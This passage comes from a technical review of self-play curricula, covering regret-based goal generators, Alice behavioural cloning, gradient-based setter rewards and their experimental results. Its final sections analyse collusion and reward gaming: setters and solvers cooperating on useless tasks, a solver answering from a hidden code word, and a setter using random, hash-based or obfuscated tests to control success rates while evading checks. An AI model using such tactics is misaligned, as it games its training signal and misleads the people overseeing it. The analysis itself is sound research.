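For example, suppose one goal has a regret of 0.6 and another 0.5. Without the bonus, the generator would propose only the first. With α = 0.1, it would propose the first 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. If the regret on the first goal then fell to zero, that goal's share of proposals would drop to about 0.7 per cent, so the solvers would still practise it occasionally. A very large α would make the proposals almost uniform and remove most of the curriculum.

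The bonus works better here than it does for Alice because a generator outputs a goal in one step. Varied actions are therefore the same thing as varied goals. (The coverage loss in Racanière and colleagues' setter is the same entropy term with the sign reversed.)

The generators also keep a replay buffer, a store of past goals and their regrets that they continue to learn from. Stored regrets go out of date as the solvers improve or forget, and replaying every goal would be expensive. CuSP instead uses the solvers' critics, networks that predict how much reward a solver will earn. It updates each regret by the rule

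regret = β × old regret + (1 − β) × new regret

Suppose both solvers could once reach a goal, so its stored regret for G_A is 0. Solver B then forgets how to reach it, and the critics now predict returns of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With β = 0.1, the stored regret becomes 0.54, and G_A is more likely to propose the goal again. If both solvers forget equally, the regret stays near zero, and the entropy bonus is the main thing that can lead G_A to propose the goal again.

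Du and colleagues tested this design on an artificial landscape where regret was the same everywhere except on one small hill. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which combines the entropy bonus with stored experience, found the hill, while two common alternatives stayed on the flat ground. When the hill moved slowly, SAC followed it only if it updated the stored regrets.

They also prove that the four-player game has an equilibrium when the sets of goals and policies are finite, or continuous under certain conditions. The proof does not establish which equilibrium training will reach, or whether its goals will be varied. They separately argue that two identical solvers give the generators no regret signal, but that exploration will eventually produce a goal neither solver can reach. A solver that learned to reach this goal would then gain an advantage, assuming it can do so without forgetting how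 to reach others. They acknowledge that their practical algorithm may not meet the conditions of the theory.

### Tests of Curriculum Self Play

The experiments used five simulated environments. One had a point moving around walls, one had a two-legged walker, and three had a robot arm that moved a ball to a target, tossed a ball at a target, or picked up a block and carried it to a target. Du and colleagues tested the solvers on random goals outside the training range. The walker, for instance, trained on positions up to 10 and was tested on positions between 10 and 20.

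They compared CuSP with three other sources of goals: uniformly random sampling, Goal GAN, and the stronger version of self-play with Alice. They trained all the solvers in the main comparison with SAC to isolate the effect of the goals. Over three random seeds per method, CuSP generally matched or beat the others. Its clearest advantage was on the walker, where only CuSP reached a particularly distant goal, although the walker got there partly by using its torso.

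Uniformly random goals did well in navigation and several of the arm tasks, where coverage mattered most. They were less useful for walking and tossing, where some parts of the goal space are much harder than others. Goal GAN also had trouble with uneven difficulty. Self-play did poorly, which Du and colleagues attribute to Alice's limited ability to explore. In the obstacle environment, Alice's goals clustered along the walls.

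The sizes of these gaps are uncertain with only three seeds, and the researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods. The learning curves also plot progress by round, and CuSP's two solvers make four attempts in total per round, so the curves do not show how much computation each method needed.

The tossing task is the most direct test of regret. Du and colleagues started with a version close to the 2020 environment designer and then added components.

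| Goal generator | Result |
|---|---|
| Regret only, one generator | Goals converged on the corners of the goal space |
| Regret only, two generators | Slightly better, but still insufficient |
| Regret and replay buffer, one generator | Slightly better, by less than adding a second generator |
| Regret, replay buffer and entropy bonus, one generator | Much more helpful on random test goals |

They conclude that regret alone is insufficient, even with two generators, and that the entropy bonus and the updated replay buffer are both crucial. The evidence is stronger for the bonus, although the walker seemed to do better without it. Updating the stored regrets added very little on random goals in the tossing and obstacle tasks, but it helped more with walking.

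Using two separate solvers also helped. In another version of the tossing task, where the generators compared two attempts by the same solver, success rose much more slowly. The researchers suggest that one solver's attempts differ too little to produce much regret.

A final experiment added a third, unreachable dimension to the goals for moving a ball to a target. Performance fell least with CuSP and most with uniformly random goals. This fits the use of regret, which gives a generator no reward for goals that neither solver can reach. The experiment did not include Alice, who can only set goals by reaching them.

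### Returning to old questions

Language-model setters can lose variety over time even when each batch of tasks looks varied. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that most self-play systems penalise similar questions only within the current batch. The setter can therefore return to question types from earlier rounds. It can also change the wording while testing the same skill.

*R-Diverse* stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It also encourages questions that use different skills. Its solver improved over five rounds of training, while R-Zero's typically stopped improving or got worse after three.

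CuSP's replay buffer brings back an old goal if one solver has forgotten it, whereas this memory discourages the setter from repeating a question even if the solver can no longer answer it, because the penalty is based only on similarity. This makes sense if the solver retains what it learns, but could prevent useful review if it doesn't.

### Rewarding tasks for where they move the solver

Two programs can be equally hard for a language model but teach it different things, and a reward based on solve rate would be the same for both. The direction-based reward in *CompassPlay* is meant to distinguish them by comparing each task with a set of reference problems.

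The calculation uses gradients. A model's loss measures how poorly it predicts a correct solution, and the gradient of the loss shows how a small change to each parameter would affect it. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task and g_ref the average gradient for the reference problems. If the model takes a training step of size η on the proposed task, the loss on the reference problems falls by approximately

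η⟨g, g_ref⟩

The brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Since a long gradient can make this number large even when it points in a rather different direction, the setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and g_ref is (1, 0). A task with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 1. A task with gradient (3, 4) has a higher inner product, 3, but a cosine of only 0.6. In single runs, using the cosine instead of the inner product gave about 2 points more accuracy on coding and 3 more on mathematics.

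A task can earn this reward only if the solver gets it right in some but not all of its eight attempts. The program also recalculates both gradients as the solver learns, so the best task can change. But neither rule requires variety within a batch, so the setter could still concentrate on whichever kind of task has the highest cosine.

The coding experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One comparison kept the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*. Another trained only the solver, although the setter still changed because both roles used the same model. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over the last quarter of training.

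| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty reward (three runs) | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Cosine reward (three runs) | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Most of the improvement came without any reward for the setter. Rewarding the setter for difficulty added about 2 points on coding and nothing on mathematics, and the cosine reward did better on both. But calculating the gradients for the cosine reward added computation, and a full run took 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When each run was limited to about 69 GPU-hours, the cosine reward led by only 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

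*CompassPlay* also includes a comparison with SOAR, which measures learning directly by training a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and rewarding the setter for the copy's improvement on reference problems. SOAR used 109 GPU-hours and finished at 42.2 per cent on coding and 33.2 per cent on mathematics, below the untrained model on both. The result comes from one run of a reimplementation that differed from the original in five ways, so it is weak evidence against SOAR itself.

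In the theorem-proving version, the factor 1 − J suppressed copying, where J is the number of distinct tokens (words or symbols) that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has a J of 1, so it receives no reward.

With this correction, the solver took 93 rounds to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as it proved in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, and it used 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 the difference was small, with 2,031 theorems proved with the correction and 2,010 without it.

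Removing each part of the reward in turn separated the effects of variety and direction. Between rounds 15 and 115, the combined reward was ahead of the difficulty reward by an average of 13.6 theorems. The cosine alone was ahead by 3.1, despite the copying. Novelty alone eliminated copying but was 7.9 theorems behind the difficulty reward. Each version was run only once, so some of these differences may be chance, but they suggest that variety helps the solver only when the new tasks also teach something relevant.

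## Training the solver to imitate the setter

The remedies so far mostly change which goals a setter proposes, but another changes what Bob learns when it fails to reach one. Alice has just reached the goal, so the record of Alice's turn shows one way to do it, and training can push Bob towards the same actions. Plappert and colleagues call this Alice behavioural cloning, or ABC. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning that adjusts a policy to make a demonstrator's recorded actions more likely in the states where the demonstrator took them.

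With the robot arm and blocks, one round of cloning works like this:

1. Alice moves the arm for 100 steps, and the program records every state and action.
2. The final arrangement of the objects becomes Bob's goal, and Bob fails to reach it.
3. The program copies Alice's record and adds that final arrangement to every step as the goal. Bob's network needs a goal as input, and Alice's does not.
4. Training raises the probability that Bob, in each of Alice's states and with that goal, would take the action Alice took.
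5. The same update also applies reinforcement learning to Bob's own attempts.

The relabelling in step 3 can turn any path, even an aimless one, into a demonstration of how to reach its endpoint. If Alice knocks a block 20 cm to the left, the relabelled record shows how to move that block 20 cm to the left.

Alice's demonstrations matter because an untrained Bob would rarely reach her goals without them. Each of the arm's actions has six components with 11 settings each, which gives about 1.8 million combinations. Bob does not need to match Alice's actions exactly, but lifting a block takes many suitable actions in a row.

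### From the 2018 version to the robot arm

The original version comes from *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, in which Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues (2018) used self-play to prepare Bob for a larger system. A higher-level policy called Charlie later steered Bob by giving it goals. Alice took a fixed number of steps, and Bob had slightly more, so that a few mistakes would not rule out success. The limits were 5 and 7 steps in a grid world with a locked door, and 50 and 70 for a simulated four-legged ant. Bob earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and Alice earned the reverse. Bob's training minimised

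L_B = E[−R_B] + α E[−log π_B(a_A | s_A)]

The first term falls when Bob succeeds more often. The second is large when Bob gives a low probability to the action a_A that Alice took in state s_A. An action with a probability of 0.05 counts as 3.0 in the average, and one with a probability of 0.5 counts as 0.7. The weight α was 0.03. The imitation term covered every task Alice proposed, including those Bob had already completed.

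These experiments do not show how much the imitation contributed, because Sukhbaatar and colleagues report no run without the imitation term. The new system did better than the 2017 form of self-play in both worlds. They credit the two-level controller, but the reward and the turn lengths had also changed.

Plappert and colleagues kept the sum of two losses:

L = L_RL + β L_abc, with β = 0.5

L_RL is the loss for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. The weight is not directly comparable to 0.03, though it looks much larger, because the two systems scale their rewards and losses differently.

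They made two changes to the imitation itself. The first is a filter, which uses Alice's path only when Bob has failed the goal. Alice may have arrived by accident or by a roundabout route, and a Bob that can already reach the goal might only get worse by copying it. The second change limits the size of each imitation step, because the plain logarithmic loss sometimes changed Bob so abruptly that learning became unstable. The new loss is

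L_abc = −E[clip(π_B(a | s, g) / π_old(a | s, g), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)], with ε = 0.2

Here π_old is Bob's policy when the program collected the demonstration, so the ratio starts at 1. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any below 0.8 with 0.8.

Suppose Bob gave Alice's action a probability of 0.05. Raising that probability lowers the loss until the probability reaches 0.06, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that point the loss stays the same, so this demonstration stops raising the probability for the rest of the update. A later demonstration of the same action would start from 0.06 and raise it to 0.072 at most. At that rate, it takes 13 updates to get from 0.05 to above 0.5. The limit is not absolute, because Bob's other training examples update the same network and can still raise the probability past 0.06.

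The formula and its explanation differ on one point. Under the formula, a demonstration also stops affecting the update when the action's probability has fallen below 0.04, so it would not help restore an action that the rest of the update had suppressed. The explanation mentions only the upper limit, which is also the only limit PPO normally applies when making an action more likely.

### What cloning does to Alice's reward

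Without cloning, Alice can keep setting a goal far beyond Bob's ability indefinitely and get 6 points each time. Bob gets no reward to learn from, and neither agent's training shifts play to other goals. With cloning, each failure that rewards Alice also trains Bob to reach that same goal by imitating Alice.

Suppose Alice has learned to lift a block and does nothing else. At first Bob always fails, and Alice gets a reward of 6. Once imitation has cut Bob's failure rate to 20 per cent, her average reward is 2, and she would get a higher average reward from any valid goal that Bob fails more often. Relying on one trick is therefore not a stable strategy for Alice, as long as she can repeat it at will and Bob can copy it.

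In 2018 Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already argued that, because Alice and Bob have the same abilities and similar time limits, Bob would quickly master any task Alice set, which would force Alice to look for new ones. But equal abilities mean only that Bob could learn the task. Imitating Alice gives Bob a practical way to learn it, even when Bob's own attempts never succeed.

The argument does not carry over to goals that resist copying. If Alice throws five dice and Bob must match them, cloning teaches Bob to throw dice, which does not help him match hers, so Alice still earns nearly 6 points a round. Alice's reward depends on whether Bob fails now, not on what Bob will learn from the failure, so training does not steer Alice towards such goals in advance. But once copyable goals earn Alice little more than 1 point, only goals that cannot be copied still earn about 6, and ordinary policy-gradient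 training will move Alice towards any it happens to find.

Cloning also gives Alice no information about which goal would be useful next. It lowers the reward for the current goal, but if small changes in Alice's behaviour lead only to other goals that Bob has mastered, Alice stays at a local equilibrium.

A more capable setter might avoid the trap of the fixed trick. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent setter has two types of dominant strategy from which the solver learns nothing useful. The first requires a very powerful set of actions, which a gripper moving blocks does not have. The second also applies to simpler games such as *Absolute Zero*.

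### Poor lessons

The demonstrations contain wasted steps because Alice's turn with blocks always lasts 100 steps, even if the useful part takes 20. Wasted steps after Alice moves the block do little harm, because Bob's turn ends as soon as the objects match the goal. But if Alice waves the arm about for 80 steps before moving the block, Bob learns to do the same.

Reinforcement learning corrects this only weakly, because with discounting a success keeps 96 per cent of its value after 20 steps and 82 per cent after 100. The filter also helps because Bob's successes produce no new demonstrations, so reinforcement learning can then shorten the route without imitation counteracting it.

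Goals that Alice reached by luck are harder to deal with, because Bob may keep failing them and so keep being shown demonstrations of them. If 5 per cent of Alice's goals are flukes that Bob always fails, and Bob fails 10 per cent of the others, about a third of the demonstrations show flukes. If Bob improves until it fails only 1 per cent of the others, that share rises to 84 per cent. Small errors add to the difficulty. If a goal depends on repeating all 100 of Alice's actions and Bob gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, Bob completes the sequence in only 37 per cent of attempts.

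These figures assume that the filter works as described and keeps demonstrations only for goals that Bob tried and failed to reach. The published pseudocode also keeps demonstrations for goals he never attempted. Once Bob fails a goal, a flag stays "false" for the rest of the episode. Alice continues to set goals, and the program stores the path to each one as a demonstration.

This could affect most of the data. If Bob fails 20 per cent of the goals it attempts, an episode with five valid goals produces 2.3 demonstrations on average, and 1.6 of them are for goals Bob never tried. If the later goals are no harder than the earlier ones, Bob could have reached four fifths of those untried goals. More than half of all the demonstrations would then be for goals Bob could already reach, which the filter was meant to exclude.

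Imitation may also help Bob learn from positions it could not have reached alone. If Bob fails to stack two blocks, for example, Alice may go on to stack a third, and the demonstration shows Bob how to continue from a stack of two.

Through imitation, Bob also learns any trick that Alice relies on, whether or not the designers wanted it. Plappert and colleagues credit cloning for Bob's ability to reproduce Alice's more awkward goals, including a tower steadied by the arm.

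A different mismatch can arise when Alice has better information than Bob. In Jansonnie and colleagues' system, Alice's inputs include velocities, the number of steps taken, and whether the fingers are touching the cube. Bob sees only positions, because the other measurements would differ too much between the simulator and a real robot. The extra inputs made it easier for Alice to discover grasping. But suppose that when the gripper is in a certain position, it touches the cube half the time, and Alice closes it only then. Bob cannot tell whether there is contact, so imitation teaches it to close the gripper half the time either way. Jansonnie and colleagues do not report any such trouble, and their Bob did learn to grasp.

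### The held-out block tasks

Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on four hand-designed tasks kept out of self-play: pushing blocks into place, flipping them to show the right faces, holding one in the air, and stacking two. For comparison, they trained four other policies directly on a mixture of these tasks. Three of these policies had a hand-designed curriculum that became harder whenever the policy's scores passed a threshold.

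| Training | How the goals became harder | Tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | They did not | None |
| Distance curriculum | Targets moved further from the blocks, and rotation counted for more | Pushing and flipping, with one block only |
| Distribution curriculum | Lifting and stacking goals became more common | None |
| Full curriculum | All of these changes, and lifted targets moved higher | Neither lifting nor stacking |
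| Self-play with cloning | Alice chose them | All four |

In the distance curriculum, a ratio of 0.25 would shorten a 40 cm push to 10 cm, and a rotation weight of 0.25 would allow an error of about 46 degrees instead of 11. Both settings gradually rose to 1. The researchers say they spent a lot of time improving these curricula and still could not match self-play.

This is a strong result for the whole system, but it does not isolate the value of Alice's goals, because Bob had Alice's paths to imitate and the four other policies, as described, had no demonstrations. Further runs, each with one component of self-play removed, show how much the demonstrations matter.

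| Component removed | Effect on the held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Cloning | Complete failure on every task |
| Clipping of the imitation loss | Slightly slower on lifting and stacking, with some instability midway |
| Filter for Bob's failures | Noticeable instability on flipping |
| Multiple goals (one per episode instead of five) | Much slower and less steady learning |

Self-play without cloning did worse than the distance curriculum, with which the agent at least learned to push and flip one block. On these tasks, Alice's choice of goals alone did not produce a useful curriculum.

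The clip and the filter made much less difference than the cloning. The test of the filter may also have been weaker than it appears. If the real program followed the pseudocode, the filtered run already included many demonstrations of goals Bob could reach, and removing the filter only added more. The single-goal run had a strict filter, since Bob attempted every valid goal, but it still learned more slowly.

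The complete failure without cloning has two possible explanations. Alice may have settled on goals that Bob could never reach, collecting 6 points a round while Bob learned nothing, which would be a degenerate equilibrium. Or Bob may have been unable to learn these skills from sparse rewards, whatever goals Alice set. Plappert and colleagues measured only Bob's success on the held-out tasks and do not report what Alice proposed in the failed run or whether its proposals stopped changing.

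The distance curriculum gives some support to the first explanation, because the same arm could learn pushing and flipping without demonstrations if the goals began close enough. Alice's goals were therefore probably a poor starting point for Bob. But the curriculum also relaxed the rotation test at first, which Alice cannot do, and it could start with targets less than 4 cm away, which Alice's validity check rules out. The ablation shows that Bob could not learn in this system without cloning, but it does not show whether cloning prevented a degenerate equilibrium. Recording Alice's goals and rewards in a run without cloning would help settle this, as would having Bob imitate a setter that acts at random.

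### Self-play with cloning in other hands

Jansonnie and colleagues wrote their own version of the game with cloning, for a different robot arm and a single cube. It was easier than the original in one respect, because goals specified the cube's position but not its rotation. They tested Bob on six variations of the task without further training and compared it with policies trained directly on each variation. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the best of four directly trained policies.

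| Variation | Bob after self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger workspace | 94 | 85 |
| Target always in the air | 94 | 94 |
| Ball instead of a cube | 85 | 100 |
| Target inside a box | 27 | 36 |
| Gripper locked shut | 2 | 92 |
| Wall between start and target | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows show that self-play with cloning can teach a robot to pick up and place an object in a second, independent implementation. The low scores do not point to degenerate play, because Bob had never encountered a box, a wall or a locked gripper during self-play and had learned to move the cube by grasping it. The researchers also found that, in their full method, the basic movements Bob learned progressed from barely touching the cube to pushing it, lifting it, and finally carrying it to any reachable position in the workspace. This progression would be hard to explain if Alice had set only one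 kind of goal.

They did not run the game without cloning, so the results do not show whether it was necessary. The directly trained policies show that sparse rewards can also be overcome without cloning. Two of the four used hindsight experience replay, which relabels the agent's own attempts as if the state it reached had been the goal. It resembles Alice behavioural cloning but does not need Alice. Direct training with this method produced the high scores in the last column, but without it no directly trained policy exceeded 4 per cent on any variation. Plappert and colleagues did not use hindsight replay as a baseline.

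The Alice that got stuck in one corner of a square in Du and colleagues' tests is a less favourable case for imitation. Its reward depended only on Bob's failures, and Bob learned with the same filter and clipped imitation loss as in the robot-arm system. Bob learned to reach Alice's goal, as expected from the argument about the fixed trick. Cloning thus removed Alice's reward for the old goal, but it did not lead Alice to a new one. The published plot covers only the first 1,000 episodes, so Alice might have escaped later, although Bob's poor scores on new goals give no sign of it.

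The 2018 ant experiment used the same kind of reward, but by the end of training Alice's goals lay in all directions around the starting point. Sukhbaatar and colleagues say that a large entropy bonus for Alice was important for maintaining this variety. The two cases suggest that imitation lets Bob catch up, but that something else has to keep Alice's goals varied.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested imitation in a related game, and its results support the same conclusion. It studied PAIRED, a 2020 method that rewards an environment designer for regret, the gap between two solvers' scores. In one experiment, where the designer drew race tracks by placing 12 points, training reached a degenerate equilibrium. The designer's early tracks gave one solver an advantage, and the other never caught up. The designer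 then drew simpler and simpler tracks and still earned regret, because the weaker solver could not drive even a plain round track after 5 million steps, while its rival managed easily.

Inspired by the robot-arm work, the researchers had the weaker solver imitate the stronger one. They also tried having the solvers imitate each other, and giving the designer and both solvers a larger entropy bonus. On the race tracks, the entropy bonus was enough to escape the degenerate equilibrium. Imitation without the bonus improved the weaker solver's driving but did not make it competitive. Mutual imitation combined with the bonus worked best. The researchers also trained solvers in mazes with 25 blocks and tested them on 12 unfamiliar mazes, with five runs per version.

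| Version | Average success in the test mazes (%) |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24 |
| One-way imitation | 18 |
| Mutual imitation | 18 |
| Entropy bonus | 45 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 59 |
| Entropy bonus and mutual imitation | 39 |

The drop from 24 to 18 is within the variation between runs, so imitation by itself made no clear difference. It helped only when it was one-way and combined with the entropy bonus. In a second set of mazes, with 0 to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus did best without imitation. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that imitation helps solvers that cannot learn even the simplest environments, but can make other solvers less able to cope with unfamiliar ones.

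This is the closest available test of whether imitation can break a degenerate equilibrium, though it differs from Alice behavioural cloning in two ways. The demonstrator is a second solver, not the setter, so imitation does not directly teach the learner a path that the setter has found. The loss also compares the two solvers' action probabilities in states that the learner visits, which provides feedback on the learner's own mistakes. Alice's record covers only the states that Alice passed through.

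No robot experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with and without cloning. The closest recent work is *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which adapts the robot-arm game to language models. A proposer writes questions on a given topic, a solver answers them, and reinforcement learning trains both. The proposer's questions come without worked solutions for the solver to imitate. Explorer-Zero's setter produces a demonstration, but the solver never sees it.

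## Collusion, and setters that control the success rate without teaching

In most of the designs discussed so far, the setter earns more when the solver struggles, and this conflict drives the curriculum. Collusion is play in which both agents gain reward from goals that teach the solver nothing. It requires rewards that favour such play and training that can lead both agents to it. A perfectly cooperative pair would choose the play that maximises the sum of their rewards.

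### What a cooperating pair would do

In the 2017 scheme, Bob earns −γt_B and Alice earns γ max(0, t_B − t_A). If Bob takes longer than Alice, the total is γ(t_B − t_A) − γt_B, which equals −γt_A. Otherwise Alice earns nothing, and the total is −γt_B. Both cases fit one formula:

R_A + R_B = −γ min(t_A, t_B)

The total is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when t_B is 0, because Alice always takes at least one step (choosing STOP counts as one). The simplest way to make t_B zero is for Alice to stop immediately, leaving Bob nothing to do. The revised scheme allows another way because the agents share a step limit. If Alice uses all 80 steps in the maze, Bob's turn ends before he moves.

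The formula also covers the case where Bob deliberately takes extra steps to raise Alice's reward. In the maze, if Alice sets a 5-step task, she gets 4 and Bob gets −4.5 if he finishes in 45 steps. If he fails, she gets 7 and he gets −7.5. The total is −0.5 in both cases. Once Bob has used as many steps as Alice, each further step moves 0.1 from Bob to Alice and leaves their total unchanged.

The robot-arm game of Plappert and colleagues has a different joint optimum. Bob earns 1 point for each object in its place and 5 more when all of them are. With n objects, the pair earns 1 + n + 5 = 6 + n when Bob solves a goal inside the placement area, and 6 + k when he fails with k objects in place. Since k is at most n − 1 after a failure, success always earns the pair more. With two blocks, the totals are 8 for a success and 6 or 7 for a failure.

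An invalid goal earns the pair nothing, and a solved goal outside the area earns only 3 + n. A 5 cm nudge and a tower earn the same if Bob reaches both, but Bob is more likely to fail at the tower. A cooperating pair would therefore choose easy valid goals. Without the validity checks and the point for a valid goal, the pair's best joint strategy would be to do nothing.

### Why separate rewards pull the agents apart

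In both systems, Alice and Bob have separate networks and neither is trained on the other's reward, so the joint optimum is unstable. Suppose Bob fails 5 per cent of small pushes and 60 per cent of lifts in the robot-arm game with one block.

| Alice's goal | Alice's average reward | Bob's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small push | 1.25 | 5.7 | 6.95 |
| Lift | 4 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

Alice would choose the push if she were trained on the total reward, but she chooses the lift when trained on her own, even though this lowers Bob's reward by 3.3 points. Similarly, in the 2017 game, an Alice that stops immediately earns zero and would earn more from any short task that Bob completes slowly.

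Agents with separate rewards can sometimes cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the other later. Bob might fail some easy goals on purpose so that Alice keeps setting them. But a round of the 2017 game contains only one goal, and training credits Bob only with reward from that round, so a deliberate failure just lowers his reward. The robot-arm game has five goals per episode, and both networks have memory, which makes such cooperation more conceivable. However, the agents act in separate copies of the scene, and Alice's inputs do not include Bob's results. A failure also ends Bob's turns for the episode, so he would lose reward without getting any easy goals later in the episode in return.

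Neither Sukhbaatar and colleagues nor Plappert and colleagues report collusion. Alice and Bob might still collude, given their joint rewards, but the way they are trained makes this less likely.

### Shared rewards, shared weights and private signals

Giving both agents the total reward would remove the conflict between them. Some systems share part of the reward. In Curriculum Self Play, for example, each goal generator is rewarded when the solver it favours does well. AMIGo's setter shares the reward for solving the puzzle, but it cannot earn that reward by setting only easy goals.

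*Search Self-play* (2025) has one language model write questions and then answer them, with both a cooperative and a competitive aim. The cooperative aim is for the solver to answer correctly using retrieved documents. This alone would favour very easy questions, while the competitive aim favours harder ones. Pursuing both aims together made training inefficient.

Sharing weights links the setter and solver less strongly than sharing a reward does. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model plays both roles, and the setter is trained to lower the reward that the solver is trained to raise. If training adjusts the setter's words using only the setter's reward, the two rewards stay separate and the setter is still penalised for easy questions. But because the weights are shared, training in one role also changes behaviour in the other.

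Collusion could matter most when no outside source supplies the answers. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the solver's reward on some tasks depends on agreement with the majority of its own answers. Hypothetically, a code word in the question could tell the solver what to answer, and its attempts would agree without any reasoning. The setter's reward favours questions that are neither trivial nor impossible, so the setter would earn no reward from a code that always worked, and the code would have to fail some of the time.

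Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, use the term "self-collusion" for a related risk that arises when one model writes both a program and its tests. They argue that if the model can see the program while writing the tests, it will write trivial ones, because the reward for passing them offsets the penalty for weak testing. Their system uses two models with opposed rewards, so the tester can safely inspect the program. The table shows average coding scores for the smallest models they trained, which have 1.5 billion parameters.

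| Models | Tester sees the program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One | No | 55.9 |
| Two | No | 55.0 |
| Two | Yes | 57.0 |

The gain appears when the tester sees the program, and splitting the model in two did not help by itself. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a single model that sees its own program, which is the case that would demonstrate self-collusion, because they withheld the program to prevent it. Their claim about self-collusion therefore rests on an argument about incentives rather than a measurement.

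When Wang and colleagues rewarded the separate tester only for producing valid tests, and not for exposing faults, it also settled on trivial ones. Easy tasks alone are therefore not evidence that the two roles are cooperating.

### A success rate that skill cannot change

A setter can also stop the solver from learning without the solver's cooperation. Suppose it sets a task whose grader ignores the solver's answer and flips a fair coin, counting heads as success. A filter that discards tasks with a solve rate of 0 or 1 will almost always keep this task, and a setter rewarded for intermediate difficulty will score well by proposing it.

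The solver learns nothing, because its reward does not depend on its actions. Policy-gradient training reinforces whatever the solver happened to do when the coin came up heads, but these updates cancel out on average. Since the task never gets easier, the setter can repeat it indefinitely.

Some setter rewards are less vulnerable. Regret is zero on average for the coin flip, because two solvers have the same chance of success whatever their skills. The reward in *CompassPlay* requires a mixture of successes and failures, which the coin flip produces, so the reward would depend on the gradient comparison to give the task a low score.

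### The best solve rate for the setter

An appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, by Wei, Sun and colleagues, develops this idea into a general argument about setters. A single language model with 32 billion parameters plays both setter and solver on real software projects. The setter puts a bug into the code and weakens the tests that would have revealed it. The solver sees which tests were weakened and has to repair the code so that the original versions pass. It earns 1 for a complete repair and −1 otherwise.

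The setter's reward depends on s, the share of eight attempts that succeed:

r = −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks

r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − 1.8s if s is between 0 and 1

Wei and colleagues point out that these rewards are opposed, since the solver's average reward, 2s − 1, rises with s. But the two rewards sum to 0.2s, not zero, whenever at least one attempt succeeds, so a colluding pair would choose bugs that the solver always fixes. The incentive is weak, because moving from one success in eight to eight in eight would raise the total from 0.025 to 0.2, while the setter's own reward would fall from 0.775 to −0.8.

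The reward formula seems to favour the lowest possible solve rate above zero. With only eight attempts, however, a very hard bug will often produce no successes at all. Let p be the solver's true chance of fixing the bug. The chance that all eight attempts fail is (1 − p)⁸, and the setter then gets −0.8 where the last line of the formula would have given 1. Its expected reward is therefore

R(p) = 1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸]

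This is highest when 8(1 − p)⁷ = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.26. (Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.2.)

| True chance of success | Setter's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.68 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 26% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.62 |

The formula implies a best success rate for the setter to target, 26 per cent. Changing the penalty from 0.8 to another value between 0 and 1 would not change this target, but allowing more attempts would lower it, to about 17 per cent with sixteen. The formula does not account for why the solver succeeds, so the setter earns the same reward for a bug that requires real understanding and is solved 26 per cent of the time as for a coin flip weighted to succeed at that rate.

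### A bug that fails at random

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable setter could create tasks whose success rate doesn't depend on the solver. They call this a dominant strategy because it would give the setter its best reward whatever the solver did. The most direct version is a test that passes at random with the desired probability.

A rule against random tests would not stop a setter from controlling the success rate without teaching. The setter could write a test that computes a hash, a number derived from the text of the solver's program, and uses it to decide whether the program passes. The same program would then always get the same result, but two slightly different programs could get different ones. If the designers also required the original program to pass, the setter could add an exception for that program's hash.

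Even with fixed tests, the setter could hide a random failure in the software and then obfuscate all the code so that the solver could not find the fault. The solver's best response would be to change nothing. According to a footnote, this is "not technically a dominant strategy", since the solver could still break the program further and lower its success rate.

The published checks prevent some of these strategies. The program restores the original test files before grading a repair, so the setter cannot hide a coin in them. But the setter also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that turns their output into passes and failures, and it could hide a coin in either. None of the listed checks repeats a test to see whether its result changes. Running a test twice would still miss a 26 per cent coin 62 per cent of the time, and no number of repeats would expose the hashed version.

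The hashed version also has a weakness. If the solver could run the test, it could keep adding blank lines until its program passed by chance. Each variation has a 26 per cent chance of passing, so at least one of ten would pass about 95 per cent of the time. The setter would then lose control of the success rate, and the solver would have learned only a useless trick.

The argument thus depends on the strong assumptions that the setter can write almost any code and that the solver cannot see through the disguise. Wei and colleagues add that even a superintelligent setter might not discover such a strategy if it were unaware of the game it was in.

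### Turning a single dial

Their other strategy, the "tunnel-vision challenger", needs much less freedom. The setter finds one feature that controls difficulty and adjusts only that. In long multiplication, for example, it could add digits whenever the solver improved. The solver's progress would eventually stop, because it cannot learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length. The setter could still choose a length that kept the success rate at its preferred level.

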